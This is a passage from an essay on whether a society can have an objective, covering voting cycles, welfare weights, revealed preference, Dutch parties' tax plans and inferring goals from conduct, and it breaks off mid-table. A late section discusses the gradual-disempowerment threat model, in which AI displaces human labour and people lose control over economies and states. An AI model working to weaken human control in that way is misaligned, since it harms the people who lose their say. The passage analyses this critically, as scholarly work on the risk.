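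Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that every voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority voting always yields a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other. (With an even number, ties can spoil the result.)

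If parliament were deciding only how much of the windfall to save, the older citizens might want to save 2 billion, the parents 5 billion and the savers 8 billion. Saving 5 billion would then beat both alternatives by two to one. But the three uses of the windfall can't be arranged on a line so that every bloc has single-peaked preferences. Voters with such preferences never rank the middle option last, and each of the three uses is some bloc's last choice.

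Letting parliament divide the money wouldn't help either. If each bloc cared only about the amount going to its first choice, these three plans would form a cycle:

| Plan | Pensions | Schools | Reserve fund | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 billion | 4 billion | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | 6 billion | 4 billion | C |
| C | 4 billion | 0 | 6 billion | A |

Any two of three blocs can always find a plan that suits them better at the expense of the third. Most budgets involve many dimensions, and Buchanan notes that Black already knew cycles can return once a decision involves more than one, even if people's preferences are single-peaked on each dimension separately.

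Discussion may make people's preferences easier to arrange along a single line. The political theorist David Miller has suggested this, and List and other researchers have found evidence that it sometimes happens. People can still disagree about what to do, as long as they agree on what the issue is.

Suppose that after a long debate, the citizens come to see the windfall as a question about time. Pensions help people now, schools help over the next few decades, and the fund helps in some future crisis. Only the savers' ranking doesn't fit this order, because it puts schools, the middle option, last. If the savers move schools up to second, schools beat both other uses by two to one, although no bloc has changed its first choice.

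But the debate might have focused instead on how easily a later parliament could get the money back. It could empty the fund in a day and cut pensions with some difficulty, but it couldn't recover money spent on building a school. On this scale, pensions would be in the middle, and the parents' ranking would be the one that didn't fit. Once the parents moved pensions to second place, pensions would win. Deliberation could produce a consistent majority either way, but the winner would depend on how people framed the question.

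### How often cycles occur

If voters picked their rankings of three options at random, a large electorate would have a cycle nearly 9% of the time. Real voters don't pick at random. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and worked out who would have won each two-way contest.

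They found no cycle that had prevented a party from winning in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one cycle among the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, and it disappeared when they corrected for groups of voters the survey had under-represented. They also looked for cycles lower down the order, and five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in their data had one.

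Cycles are rare, even in close elections, because people tend to dislike parties that are far from them on the left-right scale, so relatively few rank the middle one of three parties last. This pattern is only approximate. Strictly single-peaked preferences can't be the explanation, because almost every possible ranking turns up in a large survey. In the Dutch sample of 2017, the centrist party D66 led one rival by only 15 respondents out of 938, and that rival led a third party by 8. A cycle would have required more respondents to hold one particular ranking, which only about 50 held.

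Actual ballots give similar results. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that one candidate would have beaten every other head-to-head in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. There was such a winner in only about 74% of 22,309 polls run on a free website, but the choices in those polls were often quite unlike those in elections. A contest can lack such a winner because of a tie rather than a cycle, but some real elections do have cycles. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes one in which voters collectively preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, Resnick to Manigo and Manigo to Hutchinson.

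All these figures are about parties, candidates and the like, so we can't infer from them that cycles are equally rare when people choose between policies, especially policies that decide who gets money. The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1958 that amendments to a farm spending bill had formed a cycle in the House of Representatives. Deciding what to do with the windfall is more like voting on a farm bill than voting in a general election.

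### Riker against Mackie

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Different voting methods can select different winners from the same preferences. A skilful politician can also manipulate the agenda or introduce a new issue to split a majority, and an observer often can't tell whether this has happened. Riker still supported democracy, for the modest reason that voters can remove officials they dislike.

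Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that Riker had mistaken a possibility for a common event. He re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had offered as examples of cycles and manipulation, and argued that nearly all of them rested on doubtful guesses about people's preferences. He also thought, as the Nader example suggests, that Arrow had no good reason to insist on independence.

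The survey evidence favours Mackie on how often national elections produce cycles. It also gives him some support on voting methods, since Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4% of the winners under the Borda count would also have beaten every rival head to head. Riker has a stronger case about the methods that countries actually use. Vicente Fox won the Mexican presidency in 2000 with the most votes, but according to the survey data he would have lost to each of his rivals head to head. In the Netherlands in 2017, D66 would have beaten every other party head to head but got only 12% of the vote.

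Even if Mackie is right, a consistent majority ranking of parties falls well short of an objective for the society, because it doesn't show how much of one policy voters would give up for another.

### Why should a society be consistent?

Riker and Mackie both treat cycles as a threat to the idea of a popular will. Buchanan thought no such will existed. In 1954 he objected that Arrow had applied a standard for individual choice to a collective. He and Gordon Tullock developed the point in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In its fourth chapter, *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, they argue that only individuals choose, and that a group decision results from combining their separate choices through an agreed procedure. They see no reason to expect these decisions to be orderly or to serve any particular end, unless one thinks of society as an organism.

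They do allow that a social scientist could pick some goals and call collective action rational if it promotes those goals. They think this may be useful if nearly everyone shares the goals and accepts some way of settling conflicts between them. But it gives little guidance when people want different things from politics, as the three blocs do.

Buchanan even argued that cycles might be desirable. If one majority won permanently, the same people would always lose, whereas a cycle gives the losers a chance to join the next majority. This is attractive for a yearly budget, where parliament could favour pensions one year and schools the next. It doesn't help with the windfall, which parliament can spend only once, or with a dam, which nobody would want parliament to build, demolish and rebuild.

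Arrow first defended consistency by saying that social choices should reflect rational decision-making, which Buchanan disputed. In the 1963 second edition of his book, he gave a better reason, that the result shouldn't depend on the path taken to reach it. People can accept this without believing that society is a being with ends. A parent who learned that the reserve fund had won only because the speaker held the vote between pensions and schools first would have a fair complaint about the procedure.

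The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, agreed with Buchanan in part. He argued that nobody can tell whether a series of choices is consistent without knowing the chooser's aims, values or norms. For example, a guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one may simply be polite. Yet Sen also proved a version of Arrow's theorem that requires no internal consistency of social choice, so rejecting the idea of a rational society isn't enough to escape Arrow's problem.

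In a 1995 address, Sen separated two tasks that are both called social choice. One is running a procedure such as an election, where he thought Buchanan had a strong case. The other is judging which of several policies would be better for the people affected. Somebody has to make that judgement, and it needs to be consistent even if the society has no mind. A minister who says that pensions are better for the country than schools, schools better than the fund, and the fund better than pensions has given parliament no usable advice.

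### Comparing one person's gain with another's

A minister making such a judgement will probably ask how much each bloc cares, but rankings don't contain this information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul wants some of Peter's money, and Peter objects. Their rankings are the same whether Paul is starving or wants another sports car.

Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that measuring strength within each person isn't enough to escape the impossibility. We might learn that a parent's preference for schools over the fund is exactly as strong as her preference for the fund over pensions, but that wouldn't tell us whether she cares more than a saver does. For that we need interpersonal comparison, a way of weighing one person's gains and losses against another's.

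The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if we accept a few assumptions, only one kind of formula can combine people's utilities. His theorem uses people's attitudes to lotteries to put numbers on their preferences. Set an older citizen's utility at 10 for pensions and 0 for the fund. If she is indifferent between getting schools for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of pensions and an 80% chance of the fund, her utility for schools is 2. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

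1. Each citizen's preferences between lotteries are consistent in the way that such numbers require.
2. The society's preferences between lotteries are consistent in the same way.
3. If every citizen is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the society.

It follows that the society's utility is a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first citizen's utility, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on for all n citizens. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. If the society must also prefer any lottery that at least one citizen prefers and no citizen opposes, the weights can all be positive.

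The third assumption implies that the society's utility can depend only on the citizens' utilities. The other two imply that a fifty-fifty gamble has a utility halfway between those of its two outcomes, for each citizen and for the society. The formula that computes the society's utility from the citizens' utilities must therefore always turn halfway points into halfway points, so it has to be linear, meaning a weighted sum.

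Buchanan would presumably reject the second assumption, since it treats society as a rational chooser. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a more specific reason to doubt it. If two people need the same medicine and there is only one dose, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving the dose to one of them. But if the two people count equally, a weighted sum ranks both options as equally good.

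### Three sets of weights

Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions still has to choose the weights. Suppose that the lottery method gives these utilities for a typical member of each bloc:

| Bloc | Pensions | Schools | Reserve fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older citizens | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Parents | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Savers | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The minister might give everyone a weight of 1. Or she might double the weight on older citizens, because most of them are poor and she thinks benefits to the poor matter more. A colleague might double the weight on parents instead, because each has a child who is too young to vote and has the same stake in the decision. The totals for one member of each bloc are:

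| Weights (older citizens, parents, savers) | Pensions | Schools | Reserve fund | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 14 | 12 | 15 | Fund, pensions, schools |
| 2, 1, 1 | 24 | 14 | 15 | Pensions, fund, schools |
| 1, 2, 1 | 14 | 22 | 20 | Schools, fund, pensions |

Doubling the weight on parents produces exactly the opposite ranking from doubling the weight on older citizens. The two ministers have the same information about what the citizens want, and each has a respectable reason for their weights.

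Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The tables score every citizen's best outcome as 10 and her worst as 0, which assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. We could just as well have scored the older citizens from 0 to 20, since the lotteries fix only the proportions between a person's utilities. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 would then have put pensions first.

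Part of this disagreement is about facts. An older citizen who can't heat her home without a bigger pension probably has more at stake than a saver who would feel slightly safer with a larger fund. People make such comparisons every day, as when a nurse decides whose pain to treat first, though some economists have denied that they can be factual. If the minister could establish that the older citizens had twice as much at stake as the others, doubling their numbers would only put everybody on a common scale.

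She would still have to decide how much weight to give the same gain when it goes to different people. She and her colleague might agree on how much each pensioner and each child would gain, but disagree about whether poverty justifies extra weight. More measurement wouldn't settle that ethical question. Harsanyi's answer was that we should choose as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, which leads to equal weights on a common scale. John Rawls objected that adding up gains in this way ignores the separateness of persons. Both positions are ethical judgments rather than descriptions of what the citizens wanted.

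The minister could try to avoid the responsibility by letting the citizens vote on the weights. But each of the three sets of weights would send the money to a different use. If the citizens voted for the weights that funded the use they preferred, two thirds would prefer the first set to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first.

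## Inferring an objective from what a society does

The finance minister could look at how the country has spent its money instead of asking how to combine her citizens' wishes. Ten years ago, an earlier government spent a smaller windfall on pensions. If what shoppers buy reveals what they want, perhaps a country's old budgets reveal its objective.

### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists should stop guessing at consumers' feelings and infer their preferences from their purchases. A shopper who can afford either of two baskets and takes the first has revealed a preference for it. If she later takes the second basket when she could still have afforded the first, no strict ranking fits both purchases, and she has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to longer chains of purchases and showed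 that a shopper who never breaks it buys as if she were maximising a utility function.

The method is attractive because it yields rates of exchange, which a list of foods the shopper likes would not. If the price of bread doubles and she buys a third less, we learn something about how much bread she will give up for other things.

A single choice is weak evidence of an objective. Spending the old windfall on pensions shows, at most, that the government of the day ranked pensions above the other uses it thought were open to it. If its lawyers had warned that a court would block any spending on schools, we can't infer how it ranked schools. We also have to describe the options as the chooser saw them. Sen's guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl may like apples very much but think it rude to take the last one.

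### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, went further than Samuelson. He coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, which he used in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). In his address *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called it "bald fact" and a better starting point than people's good intentions. He saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. If a factory's managers call safety their first priority but its workers keep getting hurt, Beer would have us start from the injuries rather than from what the managers say.

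Some of his followers take this literally. Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that "the machine is never broken", so whatever an institution produces is what its designers built it to produce. The American blogger Scott Alexander replied to such claims on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that the maxim has absurd implications, such as that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Alexander thinks the hospital is obviously trying to cure everyone, but that this is hard. Pettit's test for agency supports him, because if someone invented a better drug, we would expect the hospital to use it and cure more than two-thirds.

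Many readers defended a weaker version of the maxim. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a follow-up named after the maxim's initials, the most popular reading was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. Alexander agrees, but objects that Beer's wording makes a hidden purpose the only possible explanation. I think the weaker version is good advice for auditors, but it only gives them a hypothesis to investigate.

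Beer may have meant less by the maxim than his followers do. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts slowly between garages. He speculated that for the company this was a system for tying up less money in parts, while for him as a customer it was a system for not supplying them. He accepted that an observer imputes a purpose to a system. But then a budget has one purpose for a pensioner and another for a taxpayer, and the minister can't use the maxim to find out which purpose is the country's.

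### Effects and functions

Nearly everything a society does has effects that nobody would call its purpose. In 1949 the American sociologist Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, which the participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The Hopi of Arizona, for example, held ceremonies to bring rain. These didn't change the weather, but Merton suggested that they strengthened the group by bringing scattered members together. He also warned that a practice can harm a group, or help some of its members while harming others.

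An observer can find a latent benefit in almost any practice, so the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster asked when such a benefit explains why the practice exists. Suppose that compulsory schooling keeps teenagers out of the labour market, which raises adult workers' wages. On Elster's account, higher wages would explain compulsory schooling in this way only if:

1. Schooling does raise adult wages.
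2. Higher wages benefit adult workers.
3. The people who run the schools don't intend this effect.
4. The workers don't recognise where the benefit comes from.
5. The benefit helps to keep schooling going, through some causal loop that runs through the workers.

Sociologists often establish the first two and stop there. The feedback loop is much harder to find. Competition sometimes provides one. A bakery might find a good pricing rule by chance, make money and open new branches that use the same rule, though nobody in the firm knows why it works. It is hard to think of a similar loop from adult wages back to schools, unless the workers notice the connection and vote accordingly, in which case their intentions explain the schools.

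The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster was asking for too much. He argued that we can have good evidence that a practice exists because of its benefits before we know how the benefits sustain it, much as naturalists could see that birds have hollow bones because these help them fly before Darwin explained how they arose. This seems right in principle, but it requires evidence that such practices tend to appear where they would be useful, and one country's schools can't provide that. Even a well-established function wouldn't be an objective, because it doesn't rank anything.

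### Bread and milk

Suppose that we leave purposes aside and apply Samuelson's test to a society of two people. Bea buys only bread and Milo buys only milk. Between one year and the next, the prices change places and so do their fortunes:

| | Price of bread | Price of milk | Bea's income | Milo's income | They buy | Cost of the other year's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 6 bread, 9 milk | 9 + 12 = 21 |
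| Second year | 2 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 9 bread, 6 milk | 12 + 9 = 21 |

The pair have 24 to spend each year. In the first year they bought 6 bread and 9 milk, though the second year's basket would have cost only 21, so they seem to prefer the first basket. In the second year they bought 9 bread and 6 milk, though the first year's basket would have cost only 21, so they seem to prefer the second. An economist who saw only the totals would conclude that this shopper had no consistent preferences. But Bea always wants as much bread as possible and Milo as much milk as possible. The totals changed because money moved from Milo to Bea.

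An adviser who compared the two years by adding up gains and losses in money would also get a circular answer. After the change, Bea could give up 6 of her 18 and still buy her old 6 loaves, while Milo would need another 3 to buy his old 9 pints. The gain exceeds the loss by 3, so the change looks worthwhile. But if we start in the second year and consider going back, Milo could give up 6 and Bea would need 3, so reversing the change looks worthwhile as well. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, note that this measure, averaged over consumers, has become the default for judging policies in several branches of economics, although its rankings can contain cycles. They consider it better suited to comparing one proposal with the status quo than to finding the best of many policies.

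If Bea and Milo had each had 12 to spend in both years, they would together have bought 12 bread and 6 milk in the first year and 6 bread and 12 milk in the second. These purchases would not have revealed contradictory preferences. The totals would have matched those of one person who always spends half her money on each good. Such a person would give up a little bread for enough milk, but Bea would never do that, and Milo would never give up milk for bread. We would therefore have inferred a consistent objective that neither of them held.

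### The representative individual

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that consistent individual preferences put few restrictions on total demand. They considered markets in which consumers get their incomes by selling goods, so that changes in prices also change incomes. Total demand in such a market depends only on relative prices, it doesn't jump when prices change slightly, and the goods people want to buy are worth as much as the goods they have to sell. Their results imply that, apart from complications when some prices are close to zero, any pattern of demand that meets these three conditions, however erratic, could come from a population of perfectly consistent consumers.

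Many economic models nevertheless treat a country's consumers as one large shopper, called the representative individual. This is safe if everyone would spend an extra unit of income in the same way, because then it doesn't matter who receives it, and total purchases behave like one person's. But real people spend extra income differently from one another, as Bea and Milo do.

In 1992 the economist Alan Kirman attacked the practice of treating many people as one representative individual. He argued that there was no good reason to expect a group of consistent people to behave like one consistent person, and that even when they do, they may stop doing so after a change of policy. For example, an invented shopper who fits today's purchases may react differently to a new tax than the real shoppers would. Kirman also pointed out that the representative individual can prefer one situation to another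 when every person it supposedly represents prefers the reverse, so an adviser who maximised its utility could make everybody worse off.

None of this proves that a real country's purchases are inconsistent. With enough information about who earns what, economists may still predict total demand quite well without supposing that the country wants anything.

### Four parties and their tax plans

A political party is more likely than a crowd of shoppers to have an objective that its choices reveal, because it has a procedure for settling on one programme. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, quote a line from Joe Biden's 2008 campaign: "Show me your budget, and I will tell you what you value." They try to do this for four parties in the 2002 Dutch election.

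The Netherlands is an unusually good place to try to infer a society's objective. Before each national election, the main parties voluntarily send detailed plans to an official forecasting agency, the CPB, which works out what the plans would cost and how they would affect jobs and incomes. A party therefore can't easily promise everyone more money without explaining where it will come from.

Economists who study optimal taxation normally assume a set of welfare weights, the values placed on one more unit of income for each group, and look for the tax schedule that is best under those weights. Jacobs and colleagues instead start with a political party's tax schedule and look for the weights that would make it the best one available.

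Suppose a party wants to give one euro only to people who earn 25,000. It has to lower the marginal tax rate, which is the share the state takes of an extra euro earned, just below 25,000 and raise it again just above. People earning slightly less than 25,000 will then work a little more, and people earning slightly more will work a little less. If the state loses more tax from the second group than it gains from the first, each euro it gives away will cost it more than a euro, say 1.10. If the party has already made its taxes as good as it can by its own standards, it must value the euro at exactly 1.10, because it would make the gift if it valued it at more and take money from these people if it valued it at less.

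If we ignore some small effects, such as people leaving work altogether, the weight at income z is:

g(z) = 1 + h × e × T′/(1 − T′) + e × z × T″/(1 − T′)²

Here T′ is the marginal tax rate at a given income, and T″ is how quickly that rate rises with income. The number e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep, and h measures how quickly the total taxable income at each level grows as income rises. Suppose that T′ is 50% everywhere, so the last term disappears, and that e is 0.25. Where the total income at each level is still growing and h is 0.4, the weight is 1 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 1.1. Among the highest Dutch earners, whose numbers fall very quickly as income rises, h is about −3.2 and the weight is only 0.2. If T′ were above about 56%, their weight would be negative, and the state could collect more by taxing them less.

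Jacobs and colleagues estimated the earnings distribution mainly from survey data on 29,229 employees, and took their figures for how people respond to taxes from the CPB. To find marginal tax rates, they raised each person's wage by 3% in the official tax calculator and checked how much of the increase the person kept. Their rates also include sales taxes and the gradual loss of benefits such as rent subsidies.

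### What the weights looked like

The weights that fitted the existing Dutch tax system were surprising. People without jobs had a weight only slightly above that of the working poor. The weights rose from there until about a quarter of the way up the earnings scale, stayed high until about the middle, at earnings of roughly 30,000 euros, and then fell sharply, to slightly below zero at the top.

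All four parties' plans produced the same general shape. They gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, but most of all to people with middle incomes. The left-wing parties gave relatively more to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did, as one would expect, but the differences were small. Jacobs and colleagues measured each party's departure from the existing system by how much its plan changed the variance of the weights, which is a measure of their spread:

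| Party | Main effect of its plan on the weights | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist party (SP) | Raised the middle further above the working poor, and pushed the top further below zero | 14% |
| Labour party (PvdA) | Left the advantage of the middle alone, and pushed the top further below zero | 2–3% |
| Christian democrats (CDA) | Reduced the advantage of the middle | 5% |
| Conservative liberals (VVD) | Slightly reduced the advantage of the middle, and raised the top by cutting the top tax rate | 2–3% |

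The high weight on middle incomes remained in every check. Jacobs and colleagues assumed that people's responses to taxes were 50% stronger or weaker, and looked separately at single people, single parents and various kinds of couple. But the negative weight at the top disappeared if high earners responded less to taxes than the CPB assumed, and studies of the United States and Britain haven't found a negative weight there.

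### Why "political weights"

Jacobs and colleagues call these numbers political weights rather than welfare weights, although the mathematics is the same, because they don't want to suggest that the parties were maximising the welfare of society. A party may favour the middle because it thinks people there deserve more, or because many voters are there. It may stay close to the existing system because it expects to need coalition partners, or because organised groups would block anything bolder. The method combines these motives into one number. If a government announces prosperity for all and gives most of the new money to middle-income households, we can infer from its weights whom the budget favours, but not whether the ministers believe in that aim.

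All of the study's results also depend on the assumption that parties optimise, meaning that each one chose the best tax system it could by its own standards. Some of the results make this hard to believe. The socialist party wanted to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of 90,000 euros, and the calculation produced a spike in its weights there. Taken literally, the spike means that the party cared much more about families slightly below 90,000 than about families slightly above. It seems far more likely that its experts chose a round number. The negative weights on the rich may reflect a wish to make them poorer, or just optimism about how much tax they would go on paying.

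The parties' closeness to the existing system is ambiguous for the same reason. If a party takes last year's tax code and changes a few rates, its weights will be close to the old ones even if it has never thought about the rest of the code. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may confuse marginal with average tax rates, as voters do, and that if such mistakes are important, the weights no longer reflect what the parties wanted.

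### Weights that fit no ranking

Even without mistakes, a set of weights might not amount to an objective. The weights from one tax plan show how a party would value small changes to that plan. An objective has to rank all plans consistently, including very different ones.

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in 2016 that weights could reflect ideas of fairness as well as need. For example, someone who thinks people are entitled to what they earn might give more weight to those who have already paid more tax. Sher (2021) proves that such weights lead to cycles in the ranking of tax policies, in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*.

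An invented case makes the problem visible. Ines and Tom have the same skills and tastes, but the law taxes them differently. Ines pays a flat 10,000 whatever she earns. Tom pays a percentage, which makes him work less, and he ends up paying 8,000. They are equally well off, because Tom's extra free time makes up for his lower take-home pay. Suppose that the person who pays more tax gets a weight of 2, and the other a weight of 1. Parliament now makes four changes:

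1. It cuts Ines's tax by 100 and raises Tom's by 100. The weights count this as an improvement, since 2 × 100 is more than 1 × 100.
2. It puts Ines on the percentage tax and Tom on the flat one, and adjusts the amounts so that neither gains or loses. The weights count this as neutral, but Tom now pays more tax, so he has the weight of 2.
3. It cuts Tom's tax by 100 and raises Ines's by 100, which is another improvement.
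4. It puts each of them back on their old kind of tax, again without making either better or worse off.

The country has made two improvements and no sacrifices, yet it is back where it started. By Sher's theorem, such cycles arise exactly when the weights aren't utilitarian in form. Utilitarian weights depend only on how much an extra unit of money would add to each person's welfare, so they couldn't have changed when Ines and Tom swapped taxes without gaining or losing anything.

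Sher argues that a government needs weights for more than its current tax system. If the weights imply that it should reform that system, it will want to know whether to reform the new one too, and it will then be comparing many plans. He doesn't conclude that governments must be utilitarian. They could accept that fairness is sometimes worth making everyone slightly worse off, which would let them rank plans consistently while still counting fairness. They could also follow principles, such as never taking more than half of anyone's wages, without trying to maximise anything. A party that did this might behave predictably, and an economist could still calculate weights from its tax plan, but the weights wouldn't be evidence of an objective.

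### A government that misses its target

Suppose a government promises to cut child poverty from 20% to 10% in ten years, but the rate falls only to 16%. A supporter will say the government tried and fell short, while a follower of Beer will say it got what it wanted. Studying the government's conduct more closely might settle the disagreement.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this can't work without further assumptions. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent that makes mistakes. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores what it does by how well that serves its goals, and a planner, which turns the goals into conduct and includes all the agent's biases and errors. We observe only the conduct. For any conduct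 and any goal whatsoever, there is a planner that would lead from that goal to that conduct. The government's record fits all of these descriptions:

| Its goal | Its way of pursuing the goal | Why poverty fell to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut child poverty to 10% | Sensible, but it trusts optimistic forecasts | It fell short |
| Do exactly what it did | Perfect | It succeeded |
| Keep child poverty high | Exactly backwards | It failed completely |
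| None | It follows a fixed routine whatever the goal | The routine happened to have this effect |

More observation wouldn't help, because the problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Pettit's test of varying the conditions and seeing whether a robot still rights the bottles therefore also depends on assuming that the robot isn't trying to knock them over and failing every time.

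Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even the odder descriptions are simple, so complexity is no reason to dismiss them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. Reversing both the goal and the method adds very little to a program, so a government that wants poverty but pursues it badly is about as simple as one that wants to end poverty. The perfect government and the one with no goal are simpler still, because neither requires an account of errors. A realistic account has to specify how optimistic the forecasts are, about which policies and in which ministries. Realistic accounts of individual people need similar detail. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed with irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and the effect was apparently stronger for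 chocolate than for wine.

The result holds only for programming languages in which a few basic operations are easy to express, because a program's length depends on its language. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer examples rather than a proof for the claim that realistic accounts are complicated. But the reversed government alone makes a goal hard to infer, because opposite goals become almost equally simple.

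In practice we do tell failures from secret successes, often with some confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann think we do this by sharing "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational conduct. For governments, we might assume that ministers are more often overconfident than perversely opposed to their own promises, and that officials usually mean what they write in private. If cabinet minutes then show alarm at the missed target, and the ministers raise benefits in response, we have good evidence that they wanted to reach it. An agreement in the minutes to drop the policy quietly after the election would be good evidence that they didn't.

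Several methods for inferring goals assume in advance how well the agent pursues them. Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as rational. Jacobs and colleagues assume that parties make no mistakes in designing taxes. Beer's maxim, taken literally, rules out failure, but Armstrong and Mindermann observe that someone can fail to reach an achievable goal without having wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann's model also has only one agent. A government may miss its target because the treasury wanted lower taxes, the welfare ministry wanted higher benefits and each got half of what it asked for. Calling that result the government's error would be as misleading as calling it the government's goal.

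### Drifting towards ends nobody chose

Some writers claim that whole economies, states and cultures can drift towards ends that none of their members chose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this claim about a future in which AI does most human work. They argue that societies serve human wishes fairly well today largely because they depend on people, and that this could change as the dependence weakens, rather than through a sudden takeover.

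Firms produce coffee because people will pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American GDP and labour's share at around 60%. If AI replaced most workers, more money would go to the owners of machines or be spent by AI systems, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Firms that kept humans in charge might lose out to faster competitors. In the worst case, people might struggle to afford land and energy even as their country's total output grew quickly.

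Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about states and culture. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have fewer such reasons. Harmful ideas have so far spread only through living people, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, that limit would weaken. People might notice these changes and vote to stop them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

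Elster's demand for a feedback loop is a useful test of these arguments. The loop is clearest for firms, since they compete constantly, and profitable ones grow while others close. It is weaker for states, which seldom disappear and don't produce copies of themselves. When a government builds schools because it needs skilled workers, its ministers usually know that this is why they are building them, so it is an ordinary purpose rather than a hidden function. The ministers could therefore also decide to keep the schools after the need had gone.

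The historical part of the argument also needs an extra step, because dependence protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, for example by striking or refusing to pay taxes. Slave economies depended completely on human labour, yet slaveholders ignored what the labourers wanted. AI might well reduce people's power to withhold, and then the conclusion would follow for democracies where that power has been important. Governments that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, but political scientists still dispute how far oil makes them less responsive to their citizens.

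Kulveit and colleagues could be right about the danger even if an economy has no ends of its own. They define alignment as how far a system satisfies what people want, and a system can do that well or badly without wanting anything itself. They sometimes write of markets that "optimize" for activities other than human preferences. But an economy could devote most of its energy to computing because each competitor has to keep up with the others, which is also why Heylighen and Campbell's forest grows tall. Its total purchases might not fit any consistent ranking, for the same reason that Bea and Milo's combined purchases don't.

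*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger while attributing goals only to people. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so humans can lose control without AI gaining it. A group can also lose control, on this definition, because it can no longer agree on any goals. In the windfall country, citizens could lose any effective say over pensions, schools or the reserve fund even though no person, machine or market had aimed to take it from them.

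## What a manifesto records

Nobody has to infer a group's aims from its budgets if the group has already written them down. Parties publish programmes, constitutions open with preambles, and governments sign international declarations. All of these are manifestos in the broad sense, public documents in which a group sets out agreed aims, and it is tempting to look in them for a society's objective. The case against doing so, which we can call the snapshot argument, goes like this:

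1. Only some of a society's members write or approve a manifesto, and they do so at one date.
2. They agree on its words, but not on how much of one aim to give up for another.
3. People's aims change afterwards.
4. So a manifesto can't be the society's objective.

If only the first premise is true, a manifesto might still state its authors' objective. If the second is true, it doesn't state an objective even for its authors, because an objective has to rank outcomes that contain more of one good and less of another. If the third is true, even a complete and unanimous manifesto would go out of date. How quickly that happens is a historical question, and the first two premises can be tested without answering it.

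### Who agreed to it?

A manifesto is the work of very few people. In some parties the leaders draft it and present the finished text to the conference, while in others ordinary members help to shape it. The United States Constitution begins with "We the People", but 39 delegates signed it, and enslaved people and nearly all women had no vote in electing the state conventions that ratified it.

One could reply that voters approve a party's programme by electing the party. In Britain in 2024, Labour won a large majority of seats with about 34% of the vote on a turnout of about 60%, so only a fifth of registered voters had chosen it. Even a party with more than half the votes can't assume that most people want what it promised, because voters have to accept or reject each programme as a whole. Suppose that five voters choose between two parties, X and Y, which disagree on three issues. Each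 voter picks the party she agrees with on more of them:

| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Transport | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | X | X | Y | X |
| Ben | X | Y | X | X |
| Carla | Y | X | X | X |
| Dev | Y | Y | Y | Y |
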